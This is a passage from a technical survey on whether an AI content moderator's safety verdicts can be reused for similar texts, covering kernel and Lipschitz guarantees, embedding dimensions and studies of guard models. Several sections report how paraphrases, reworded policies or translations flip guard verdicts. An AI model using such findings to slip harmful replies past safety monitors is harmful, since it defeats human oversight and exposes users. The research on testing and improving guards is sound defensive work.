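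Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar effect in real conversations. ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their chat histories, and a language model rated the risk of 5,657 health conversations twice, the second time with a summary of what the user had revealed earlier. In each country, 25% to 26% of the conversations first rated low-risk were rated high-risk when the summary was included. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, with the share rated high-risk rising from between 28% and 38% to between 55% and 68%.

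Reading a list of someone's illnesses might simply make a judge more cautious. Kempermann and colleagues' results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because advice to people with low vulnerability scored the same or slightly higher when the judge had a description of them. But both studies used language models as judges, and neither measured whether anyone came to harm.

If these ratings are roughly right, a verdict that health advice is safe for one person often doesn't carry over to the same words sent to someone else. Asking users to include more about themselves in the prompt may not be enough. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to each prompt, the gap between the two ratings narrowed but didn't close.

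### Adding the prompt to the embedding

The prompt is the easiest context to add, but it can't replace the reply. In Mishra and colleagues' data, the labels on the prompt and the reply agreed only 50.5% of the time, mostly because models gave safe replies to malicious prompts. Some of those prompts were labeled malicious for trying to override a chatbot's instructions, which isn't always a request for something harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, only 18 drew one from all seven. A verdict on one model's reply is therefore poor evidence about another model's reply to the same prompt.

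Adding the prompt to the reply has produced mixed results. Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, fitted separate models of how embeddings change from one token to the next in safe and unsafe text, and classified new text by which model predicted it better. In their example of why the prompt should help, a customer asks where a parcel is, and the chatbot approves a $250 refund. Each message looks harmless alone, but the customer never asked for a refund.

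On Aegis, adding the prompt raised F1 by 1.7 points with embeddings from Llama 3 and lowered it by 1.0 with those from Qwen. On texts of at least 150 tokens, it raised F1 by about four points with both. Some of that gain may come from recognising risky prompts rather than from relating the reply to its prompt, because Aegis prompts alone help predict the verdict.

Kadadekar's matched data remove that advantage, and including the prompt made the results worse. Kadadekar embedded each prompt and reply together and scored the result by whether it was more similar to the safe average or the unsafe one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the AUC was 0.670 to 0.738 for replies alone and 0.615 to 0.705 with the prompt included. It also fell for all four embedding models on BeaverTails. Both replies in a pair have the same prompt, so including it makes their embeddings more alike, and the difference between the replies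 accounts for less of each embedding.

Comparing prompts and replies separately might avoid this. A system could carry a verdict over only if the new prompt and the new reply each closely match the old ones. For medical advice, it could also require similar answers to a few questions about the user's health. Each added condition removes some wrong matches but also leaves fewer judged texts that match, so the system avoids fewer new judgments.

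### Testing neighbours instead of averages

None of these studies measured how often the verdict on the nearest judged reply on the same topic is also right for a new reply. To measure this, researchers could collect many replies to each of several hundred prompts, including informative safe replies, unsafe replies and refusals for every prompt. People would judge each reply together with its conversation. The researchers would then find each reply's nearest neighbour among the other replies to the same prompt and check whether the two verdicts agree.

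The test should compare how often a reply's safety label matches its neighbours' labels with how often it matches the label of a random reply to the same prompt. If half of the replies to a prompt are unsafe, a random reply's label will match about half the time. The researchers should also match replies by length and style alone, since those features worked better than similarity to the safe average in Kadadekar's audit. Running the whole test with and without refusals would show how much of the clustering refusals cause. If, without refusals, neighbours agree no more often than random replies, similarity within a topic can save few judgments except those on refusals.

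The researchers could measure the effect of context by attaching some of the same replies to different users and purposes and having people judge them again. The share of verdicts that change would set a minimum error rate for any method that sees only the reply. The ratings from ChatGPT users suggest that this share could be large for health advice. It may be close to zero for replies about debugging code, where the quality of the embedding would matter more.

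## Whether the required smoothness bound can be known

Even if an embedding separates safe texts from unsafe ones, the kernel guarantee holds only if the user can supply B, the upper bound on the safety score's RKHS norm. The researchers who have criticized this requirement most strongly work on safe optimization themselves, mostly for robots and other machines, and have proposed several ways around it.

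### Why nobody can look up B

The norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the norms of some simple curves under three Matérn kernels. The wave sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21.2 under the middle one and 64.7 under the smoothest. The V-shaped curve |x| has a norm of 1.5 under the roughest kernel, but its norm is infinite under the other two. For text, B would likewise depend on the embedding model, the kernel and its length scale, as well as on what people consider harmful.

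A finite B usually exists, because there are only finitely many texts of limited length. If the kernel is squared exponential or Matérn and no two texts share an embedding, the smallest valid B is √(fᵀK⁻¹f), where f is the vector of true scores for all the texts and K is the matrix of kernel values between them. But computing this B requires judging every text, which the bound was meant to avoid.

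Leaving texts out of the calculation can only lower the computed norm. In the earlier linear example, two similar texts with the same score required a norm of only about 1. An unread third text that forms a close minimal pair with one of them could raise the true norm above 14, and it would be impossible to tell this from the first two scores.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary knowledge about a problem into an upper bound. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) restate this work for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* and conclude that methods relying on such a bound cannot currently ensure safety in practice.

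Most users therefore still fix β at a constant, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026). This often voids the guarantee but may still give usefully cautious behaviour. Other work, such as *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), keeps the guarantee by assuming the norm is known.

### Guesses that are too low or too high

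Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong guess. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10, and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run. In one version they fixed β at 2. In the others, which they call Real-β-SafeOpt, they computed β from B with the formula given earlier and allowed a 1% chance of failure. The last row of the table shows how far, on average, the runs got from the safety threshold toward the best possible value.

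| | β fixed at 2 | B = 2.5 (too low) | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that never started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% |
| Runs with an unsafe trial, average function | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Progress towards the best value | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |

When B was four times too low, the rate of unsafe runs averaged across functions was within the permitted 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and on the worst function the rate was 13 times the limit. The 2,862 unsafe runs with β = 2 mentioned earlier also come from the worst function, so they overstate the typical danger. A moderator, however, has only one safety function and can't tell whether it resembles the average or the worst.

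Setting B too high isn't a good solution either. At twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs never started, and even the correct norm stopped nearly a third. A moderation system with the same problem would send almost every text to a judge.

Real-β-SafeOpt removes the arbitrary β but still needs the smoothness bound B, a suitable kernel and a limit on the noise. When Fiedler and colleagues gave it a length scale four times too long, it made unsafe trials again. None of these assumptions is easier to justify for text than for a robot.

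### LoSBO: a limit on slope and a limit on noise

Fiedler and colleagues' own answer is LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. It drops B from the safety rule and uses two other numbers, the Lipschitz constant L and the largest error E that a reported score can contain. If a judge gives a text the score y, LoSBO accepts another text at distance d when

y − E − L × d ≥ 0.

For example, with y = 1, E = 0.2 and L = 2, it accepts every text within a distance of 0.4, which means a cosine of at least 0.92. If L and E are right, every accepted text is safe. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which text to judge next, so a bad kernel can waste judgments but can't cause a false acceptance.

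In the same experiment, LoSBO made no unsafe trials, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs and got 90.9% of the way to the best value. But Fiedler and colleagues had computed L from the test functions and added 10%. The experiment therefore shows how well LoSBO works with a correct L, but not how a user would find one.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe point out that engineers can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. Engineers may also know how much a sensor can err. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety limits at once, each with its own L. A moderator could use this extension to score fraud, self-harm and weapons separately, but would need a value of L for each.

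No physical law limits how fast harm can change with an embedding. With cosine similarity as the kernel, L is no easier to find than B, because the two limits are then the same. LoSBO still has an advantage here because it doesn't require the score to be linear.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) also assumes a known L, on the grounds that L can be more intuitive to estimate from data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes one way to estimate it. The user draws a batch of random pairs from existing data, records the steepest slope among those pairs, and repeats this many times. The user then fits a curve to these maxima to estimate the steepest slope possible.

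Fiedler and colleagues object that measuring slopes takes trials, which must also be safe. This objection matters much less for text, as does SafeOpt's ban on unsafe trials. The greater difficulty is that the steepest pairs may be rare. If one pair in a million is a minimal pair, a sample of 10,000 random pairs has a 1% chance of containing one. The fitted curve can't make up for this if minimal pairs are a separate group, much steeper than the sampled pairs. Moderators could instead write minimal pairs and measure those. This could show that a proposed L is too low, but never that it is high enough.

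The noise limit may be even harder to justify. Suppose safe texts have a true score of +1 and unsafe ones −1. A judge who calls an unsafe text safe makes an error of 2, so if this can ever happen, E must be at least 2. The left side of the rule is then never above −1, and LoSBO accepts nothing. SafeOpt can tolerate such a judge if the errors average out over many texts, but LoSBO relies on single scores. Replacing B with L and E therefore makes much less sense for human annotators, who often disagree, than for an accurate sensor.

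### PACSBO: estimating the norm from scores

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) try to learn B during the run. They start from the fact that the norm of the Gaussian process's prediction usually rises towards the true norm as scores come in.

1. A small neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, looks at this rise and predicts where it will end.
2. The system generates many random functions that fit the scores observed so far, apart from noise, and computes their norms.
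3. It accepts the network's prediction as B if the prediction exceeds the average of these norms by a margin for sampling error.
4. If the prediction is too low, the system generates more random functions. Once it reaches a maximum number, it multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

In an example with a true norm of 1, the procedure required B to be at least 5.71 after 5 scores, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so it became less cautious with more scores. In another test, both SafeOpt and PACSBO started with settings that made the function look about five times smoother than it was. SafeOpt made unsafe trials, while PACSBO corrected its estimate and stayed safe.

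The guarantee for B assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that functions can be constructed for which this assumption fails, especially if the true norm is very large and there are few scores. They also leave a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to later work.

Tokmak and colleagues supplied that proof in 2025 under a different assumption, that the norm of the true function is one more draw from the distribution that produces the norms of the random functions. The system generates 1,000 random functions and discards some of those with the largest norms. It then sets B to the largest remaining norm or the network's prediction, whichever is higher. With their settings, the system can discard nearly 80 functions and there is still 99% confidence that B has at least a 90% probability of being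 high enough. Combined with a 1% allowance for noise, this gives a probability of at least 89% that a whole run is safe.

They tried the estimate on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for only two. They also tuned a real pendulum and simulated robots with up to eight adjustable parameters, and no trial was unsafe. On the simulated robots, SafeOpt often made unsafe trials when the guessed norm was small. With a large guess, it mostly explored too little or stopped early.

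These results are encouraging for machines, but Tokmak and colleagues concede that their assumption amounts to a "sampling oracle", a source of random functions that behave like the unknown one. Their random functions are sums of kernel bumps with random heights and positions. Nobody has shown that human judgments of harm look like such sums. A moderator could perhaps use the scoring rules of many existing guard models as the sample instead. Such a sample would have some basis in real judgments, but each rule's norm would be as hard to measure as the norm of the true score.

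Tokmak and colleagues also estimate separate norms for small regions around the scored points, so that one rough region doesn't force caution everywhere. This would suit text, because a small edit probably changes the safety of a lullaby less than the safety of a passage about drug doses.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) drops the norm altogether. The user supplies a model that generates random functions, which may contain sudden jumps, and the band for each option runs from the lowest to the highest value these functions take for it. Such a model could represent the jump from "cold" to "hot" in the radiator advice. But the user would have to specify how often such jumps occur and where, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model. The method also requires many random functions, about two million for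 a 99% guarantee on 10,000 texts with the basic version of the theorem.

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without using random functions. They measure the true function on finer and finer grids, compute the norm of the smoothest curve through the points each time, and extrapolate to an infinitely fine grid. In 15 of the 16 test cases with a known finite norm, their upper estimate was at or above the true value, and in the other it was 0.002% too low. However, the method needs scores without noise, and its tests used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. Even with two grid points per dimension, an embedding of 384 numbers would require 2³⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵, judgments.

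### What 384 dimensions do to the guarantee

Knowing B would not be enough if the guarantee took too many judgments to become useful. How many it takes depends on the maximum information gain, which enters the standard formula for β from *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017). For T judgments and embeddings with d numbers, the known upper limits on this gain grow as follows, ignoring constants:

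- linear kernel: d × log T;
- squared exponential kernel, also called RBF: (log T)^(d+1);
- Matérn kernel with smoothness ν: T^(d/(2ν+d)), apart from logarithms.

Slower growth is better, but for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and 384 numbers, the rate is T^0.987, which is almost proportional to T. In the worst case, then, each judgment gives very little information about other texts.

The effect on cumulative regret is severe. For Matérn kernels, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). Shekhar and Javidi (2022) note in *Instance-Dependent Regret Analysis of Kernelized Bandits* that existing algorithms already match this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The table uses ν = 2.5.

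| Numbers per text | Worst-case regret grows as | Trials needed to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.58 | 5 times as many |
| 5 | T^0.75 | 16 times as many |
| 20 | T^0.90 | 1,024 times as many |
| 50 | T^0.95 | about 4 million times as many |
| 384 | T^0.9936 | about 2¹⁵⁶ times as many |

The last figure is about 7 × 10⁴⁶. It is so large because a Matérn function can have a small dip in one place that barely changes its values elsewhere. Even dividing the space in half along each of 384 directions gives 2³⁸⁴ boxes, any of which could contain an unsafe dip.

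### Whether real texts need so many dimensions

Defenders of the kernel approach can reply that these rates describe the hardest function a kernel allows. Shekhar and Javidi point out that such limits don't show how a common algorithm performs on a particular problem. Real texts may also occupy only a small part of the embedding space. For example, an embedding can have 384 numbers while most of the differences between texts lie along 20 directions.

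Researchers can check this part of the reply without any safety judgments, because the information gain doesn't depend on the scores. *Efficient kernelized bandit algorithms via exploration distributions* (2025) describes the maximum information gain as a measure of a kernel's effective dimension.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 texts and the score is linear, with B = 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and δ = 5%. If the texts are spread evenly over 384 directions, the information gain is about 1,510, β is 56 and the band is ±1.1, which is too wide to be useful for scores around 1. If they are spread evenly over 20 directions, the gain is about 108, β is 16 and the band is ±0.07. The 10,000 judgments would then determine almost every verdict, as long as new texts also stay within those 20 directions.

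A low effective dimension doesn't prove that the main directions contain the information about harm. In the earlier three-number example, the sign of the smallest number showed whether a text was negated, so a method that kept only the two largest numbers would have discarded that information. Attackers can also write unusual texts that lie outside the directions in which ordinary texts vary.

Linear kernels scale much better than Matérn kernels. Under the d√T bound given earlier, halving average regret takes four times as many trials whatever the dimension. But they require the true score to be linear, which is a strong assumption. For instance, too little and too much insulin are both dangerous. If an embedding places three pieces of advice in order of dose along a short arc, no linear score can make the middle one safe and the other two unsafe.

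Kadadekar's linear classifiers are the most relevant evidence so far. If harm were linear in those embeddings, the classifiers' AUC should approach 1 with enough accurately labelled examples. On human-labelled replies, it was at most 0.843. Labelling errors and limited training data may explain some of the gap, and better embeddings might narrow it, but these results give no reason to assume exact linearity.

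An algorithm also can't find the right smoothness without losing some performance. Liu (2023) proved in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* that no algorithm can achieve the best possible regret for two different degrees of smoothness at once. An algorithm designed to handle rough functions must learn smooth ones more slowly than one designed for smooth functions.

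To support the reply, researchers would need to show that a small number of directions predicts safety verdicts on new texts as well as the full embedding does, including on minimal pairs. They would also need to check the bands by having people score new texts and counting how often the scores fall outside them. As in the proposed test of small edits, 299 texts without a failure would show a failure rate below 1%. This test needs neither B nor L, but its result applies only to texts from the same source as those tested, which excludes an attacker's texts.

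## Which smoothness assumptions safety judgments satisfy

Many uses of similarity require weaker assumptions than the kernel guarantee does. For example, a moderator who can accept a known average error rate doesn't need a bound that holds for every text. The table lists five assumptions, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Assumption | What it would permit |
|---|---|
| Equivalent texts get equal verdicts | Carrying a verdict over to any confirmed paraphrase |
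| Most near neighbours agree | Carrying verdicts over with a known average error rate |
| Verdicts are smooth away from a boundary | Carrying verdicts over in some regions and asking a judge in the rest |
| A Lipschitz bound holds everywhere | Guaranteeing verdicts within a fixed distance of each judged text |
| The RKHS norm has a known bound | Combining many judgments into guarantees that reach further |

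The order is only rough, because equivalence does not depend on embeddings. Even a strict limit on how fast verdicts change with embedding distance would allow two paraphrases to get different verdicts if their embeddings were far apart.

### Equivalent texts get equal verdicts

If two replies mean the same thing and reach the same reader in the same context, they should be equally harmful. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether guard models score such replies equally. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, then paraphrased each reply and discarded the paraphrases it rated as changing the meaning. Six guard models gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing unsafe from safe.

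The table groups the original replies by score: confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). It gives the share of originals with at least one paraphrase that received the opposite label. The last two columns average the three groups equally, before and after the training described below.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe | Average | Average after training |
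|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 29.8% | 15.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 35.0% | 6.5% |

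For Llama Guard 3 8B, half of the confidently unsafe replies had a paraphrase that the guard called safe, while only one in 400 confidently safe replies had one that it called unsafe. The percentages for confidently unsafe replies are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, so there were probably few of these replies, which would make the percentages imprecise. The percentages also depend on how many paraphrases each reply had, because a reply counts if the verdict changes on even one of them.

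The small figures matter most for false acceptances. If a system carried a safe verdict over from a confidently safe reply to its paraphrases, its verdicts would almost always match the guard's. For unsafe replies, carrying the verdict over might even be better than running the guard again. If the paraphrases are equivalent to the unsafe reply, a safe verdict on any of them is a mistake that the carried-over verdict would correct.

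### Whether the paraphrases are equivalent

Pinneri and Louizos checked their filter on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs the filter accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64% at 4 or higher. Precision passed 90% only when pairs rated 3, which can differ in important information, also counted as equivalent, or when the filter accepted so few pairs that it missed more than 93% of the equivalent ones.

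This test was harder than the filter's actual task because only a quarter of the pairs were equivalent, and a model told to paraphrase will produce a much higher share. If 80% of its candidates were equivalent and the filter's error rates stayed the same, about 96% of the accepted paraphrases would be equivalent. But with ten accepted paraphrases per reply, more than a third of the replies would still have at least one that wasn't equivalent.

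Some published examples from a later test, which used unusual styles, are doubtful because the change in Llama Guard's score may reflect a real difference between the two texts. One example rewrites "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorised people in, and the score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. Another rewrites a formal sentence about people being required to return to their national jurisdictions as "They should go back to their own country", a familiar taunt, and the score falls from 0.50 to 0.02.

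Refusals that people wrote and checked by hand give cleaner evidence. Across prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average score of 0.98. But on at least one prompt, it scored this sentence 0.96 lower than a longer refusal. Neither refusal gives the user anything harmful, so the difference must come from the guard.

### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply about the same score, using no human labels. For each set of paraphrases, they computed a target score p̂ and reduced the average distance between the individual scores and the target:

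loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Labels flipped least often when the target was the mean paraphrase score, but mainly because the guards drifted towards labelling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. The best-performing method sets the target at the 25th percentile when a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, at the 75th when a few score much less safe, and at the 40th otherwise.

With this target, the average flip rate fell by between 45% and 81%, depending on the model. Accuracy on the human-labelled replies in BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points in five models and fell by 0.1 points in the sixth. ShieldGemma 2B ended with the fewest flips but labelled only 49% of the BeaverTails replies correctly, so a low flip rate does not imply high accuracy.

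The improvement only partly extended to styles not included in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips from confident unsafe judgments fell in all six models, but flips from confident safe judgments rose in three, including from 6.5% to 10.0% in Llama Guard 3 8B. Training on doubtful paraphrases is also risky because it teaches a guard to ignore differences that may matter. After training, the score for advice on preventing unauthorised access was 0.44, so the guard now called this harmless advice unsafe.

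### Rough judges and rough harm

The smoothness theorems concern the true safety score f, but researchers can observe only a judge's score, which is f plus the judge's error. When the observed score jumps between two similar texts, either f or the error may have caused the jump. Equivalent paraphrases help to separate these causes because f stays the same, so any jump comes from the judge's error. Minimal pairs provide the opposite check because f itself jumps, so a judge that gives both texts the same verdict is wrong about one of them.

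*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) measures how often a judge's two verdicts differ on such pairs, and how often both are right, in material that combines text and images. If the verdicts differ in 80% of pairs but both are right in 60%, the judge has called the harmful version safe and the harmless one unsafe in 20%. A good judge would score near 100% on both measures and almost never change its verdict between paraphrases.

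Some judges change their verdicts even when the judged text stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked language models to judge records of AI agents' actions against a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that each new version kept the same meaning. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the number that changed when they reran the same prompt. Moving the policy's exceptions to a separate section at the start had the largest effect in three of the four judges.

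Between 18% and 43% of the flips occurred in clear cases where the policies had the same meaning. This share would probably be higher in ordinary use, because half of the sample was deliberately ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the source dataset. The four judges were small, inexpensive models. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, had no more flips after equivalent rewording than after a rerun.

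Newer results on rewording also show smaller effects. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that decide whether an agent's next action is safe. They kept the action fixed and reworded the user's request in six ways, with trivial spacing changes as a control. For every general-purpose guard, rewording in English changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than the control did. Translation had a larger effect. In the nine smallest guards, the average excess over the control ranged from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic.

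These figures are consistent with the paraphrase results because the wording of the judged action didn't change. A stable verdict also doesn't prove that a guard understood the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same 3,660 verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so its verdicts would have been stable however the request was worded.

Rough harm, meaning harm that changes sharply between similar texts, makes it dangerous to extend a verdict. A rough judge, whose errors depend on wording, is instead a reason to pool verdicts from several equivalent texts, as in the earlier vote among three judged texts.

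An estimate of smoothness based on a guard's scores measures how the guard behaves, which can differ from how safety itself varies. The estimate may overstate how much safety differs between similar texts because the guard overreacts to wording, or understate it because the guard misses edits that matter.

### Most near neighbours agree

*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) states this assumption precisely. A dataset satisfies it for k neighbours and an error rate δ if each text and its k nearest neighbours all have the same true label with probability at least 1 − δ. With one neighbour and δ = 2%, a system that copies the nearest correct verdict would be wrong at most 2% of the time on average, but the assumption doesn't limit how often it would be wrong on texts chosen by someone who searches for the exceptions.

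The rate at which similar texts share a label means little unless it is compared with the rate for random pairs. If one text in a thousand is unsafe, two texts picked at random have the same label 99.8% of the time.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, applied the assumption that similar texts have the same correct label to 11 safety datasets of user comments and chatbot conversations. They embedded every text and compared its label with those of its neighbours. They estimated how many labels were wrong from how often neighbouring labels agreed, then changed the labels that agreed least with their neighbours' labels. They changed 6.16% of labels on average, from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for a set of Anthropic conversations.

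Some of the corrections are clearly right. In one BeaverTails example, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books and is told that this can't be done legally. Annotators had labelled the exchange unsafe, and the method changed the label to safe. But the method would treat a correctly labelled minimal pair the same way. If the hot-engine advice were labelled unsafe and had a dozen cold-engine neighbours labelled safe, its label would look like an annotator's mistake.

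Real data contain similar cases. In SafeRLHF, Zhu and colleagues embedded each reply together with its prompt, so a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt can be close neighbours even though their different labels are both correct. People didn't check all of the corrections, so the 6.16% includes labelling errors and correctly labelled exceptions in unknown proportions.

Models trained on the corrected labels scored higher. On BeaverTails, the accuracy of the language model BERT rose from 88.4% to 92.1%, but the test labels had been corrected the same way. When Zhu and colleagues tested only on texts whose labels the method had not changed, the gain shrank from 3.7 points to 0.4. The second test excludes every disputed text, including any minimal pairs, so neither test shows whether the exceptions were errors.

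*Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) uses agreement between neighbouring texts to clean up quality ratings of training data, and it raises the same worry about texts that differ by a few tokens. It answers partly that quality also depends on features other than correctness, such as rarity. That answer doesn't carry over to safety judgments, because one wrong word can decide them.

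Direct evidence on whether neighbouring texts share a verdict is mixed. Only 34.6% of the Bluesky posts that most resembled moderated ones were unsafe. In CaseLaw, votes among neighbours gave the right label far more often, but only after a trained model had picked out the relevant passages. The assumption seems to hold for some embeddings on some topics. Moderators can check it for their own traffic by judging a random sample of close pairs.

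### Verdicts are smooth away from a boundary

Under this assumption, the probability that judges would call a text unsafe changes gradually with the embedding, and the majority judgment changes only where that probability crosses 50%. *Nonparametric adaptive active learning under local smoothness condition* (2021) discusses a learning method that relies on this assumption. The method obtains the labels of a point's neighbours and uses them to infer the point's own label, which is correct for points relatively far from the 50% boundary. To limit the number of errors, the theory also requires that few points be near the boundary. For example, it could require that at most 10% of texts have a probability between 40% and 60%, at most 5% between 45% and 55%, and so on.

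The baby-bath series fits this description, since a judge could copy verdicts for 37 °C and 60 °C and read the cases in between. The guard models fit it too, at least near the safe end, because they changed their labels far more often on ambiguous replies than on confidently safe ones.

The radiator advice doesn't fit this assumption. Nearly every judge would call the cold-engine version safe and the hot-engine version unsafe, so neither text is ambiguous. If their embeddings are close, the boundary between safe and unsafe runs through a narrow gap between two easy cases. A judge's confidence in a verdict therefore doesn't measure how different another text can be before the verdict stops applying, and a system that asked for help only on ambiguous texts would miss such pairs. Local generalization, the condition that Plaut and colleagues use, also has to hold across this gap, although it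 counts only the harm from a wrong verdict.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, checked whether whole regions around harmful texts get the same verdict. They trained three guard classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen through each. They then drew boxes around the texts' positions in the classifier's last layer. The final step of such a classifier is a weighted sum z = w·x + b, which a fixed rising curve turns into a probability. The lowest z in a box with sides from lᵢ to uᵢ is

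Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

so a single calculation shows whether the classifier would call every point in the box harmful. In all three classifiers, every setting they tried, with one large box or several small ones, left points that the classifier would call harmless.

This is weaker evidence against smoothness than it appears. A corner of a box may not correspond to any text. The classifiers also gave some of the harmful texts used to draw the boxes scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070, and a box that contains a misjudged text fails however smooth the classifier is. The last step is very smooth, since it is a weighted sum followed by a gentle curve. Kezins and colleagues checked only that step, and they tested the classifiers' verdicts, not whether the texts were harmful.

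With bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same texts in place of the boxes, the classifiers labeled 90% (GPT-2), 80% (Llama) and 55% (BERT) of the distribution as harmful. Lowering BERT's threshold for harm raised its figure to 100%, but its overall accuracy fell from 90% to 70.5% because it flagged many more harmless texts.

Smaller regions are less likely to include sentences of the other class. *NLP Verification* (2024) builds regions around sentences and their slightly altered versions, and uses the term "embedding error" for regions that also capture sentences of the other class. In one comparison, on a dataset of questions that may or may not ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, the highest rate was 0.09%, and some of those cases came from doubtful labels. This is encouraging for very close neighbours, but the sentences of the other class were not written as minimal pairs.

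### A Lipschitz bound holds everywhere

Under a Lipschitz bound, the score can change by at most L per unit of distance, so if a text scores +1, every text closer to it than 1/L is safe, without exception.

For a judge whose inner workings are known, such as a neural network, researchers can sometimes calculate L. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) does so for text classifiers by multiplying together the limits for each layer. It measures the distance between two texts as the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. It distinguishes a global constant, which is valid for any two sentences, from a local one, which is calculated for a particular sentence and is never larger, but may not hold for other sentences.

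Under edit distance, such a bound guarantees little when harm changes abruptly. Turning "cold" into "hot" takes three character edits. If the two pieces of radiator advice score +1 and −1, L is at least 2/3 per edit, so the bound can guarantee the safe verdict only for texts that differ by a single character. It doesn't cover the paraphrase about letting the motor cool, which is dozens of edits away. A smaller local constant could extend the guarantee to more texts around a lullaby, but to choose one, the user must already know that no minimal pair is nearby.

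Assuming that a score is mathematically smooth doesn't give a useful L either. Singh and colleagues require a twice-differentiable toxicity classifier and propose replacing one that isn't with a smooth approximation. But a curve can be differentiable everywhere and still rise from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.001. Where the original score jumps, a smooth approximation must be either steep or inaccurate near the jump.

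The average of local slopes can be far smaller than the largest slope. *Functions with average smoothness* uses the average instead of the maximum and obtains tighter bounds on a learner's error on new data. If 999 texts have a local slope of 0.1 and one has a slope of 14, the average is 0.11. That supports a low average error rate, but whether the judgment on the steep text carries over to a similar text still depends on the slope of 14.

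### What one close pair costs

A bound on the RKHS norm implies a Lipschitz bound. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives the short proof of this well-known fact. The value f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(·, x), the function that gives the kernel value between x and every other text. It follows that

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ × d(x, x′),

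where d is the distance defined by the kernel, which for cosine similarity s is √(2 − 2s).

If two texts have a similarity of 0.98 and scores of +1 and −1, their distance is √0.04 = 0.2 and their scores differ by 2, so B must be at least 2/0.2 = 10. With B at 10, a text with a score of +1 guarantees that another text at distance d is safe only if 1 − 10d is above zero, so the distance must be below 0.1 and the similarity above 0.995. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.96, like the one in the SONAR example, is far outside that range.

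The guarantee always reaches half the distance between the closest texts with opposite verdicts. If those two texts have similarity s, the guarantee requires a similarity of 1 − (1 − s)/4.

| Similarity of the closest pair with opposite verdicts | Smallest possible B | Guaranteed safe only above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 3.5 | 0.96 |
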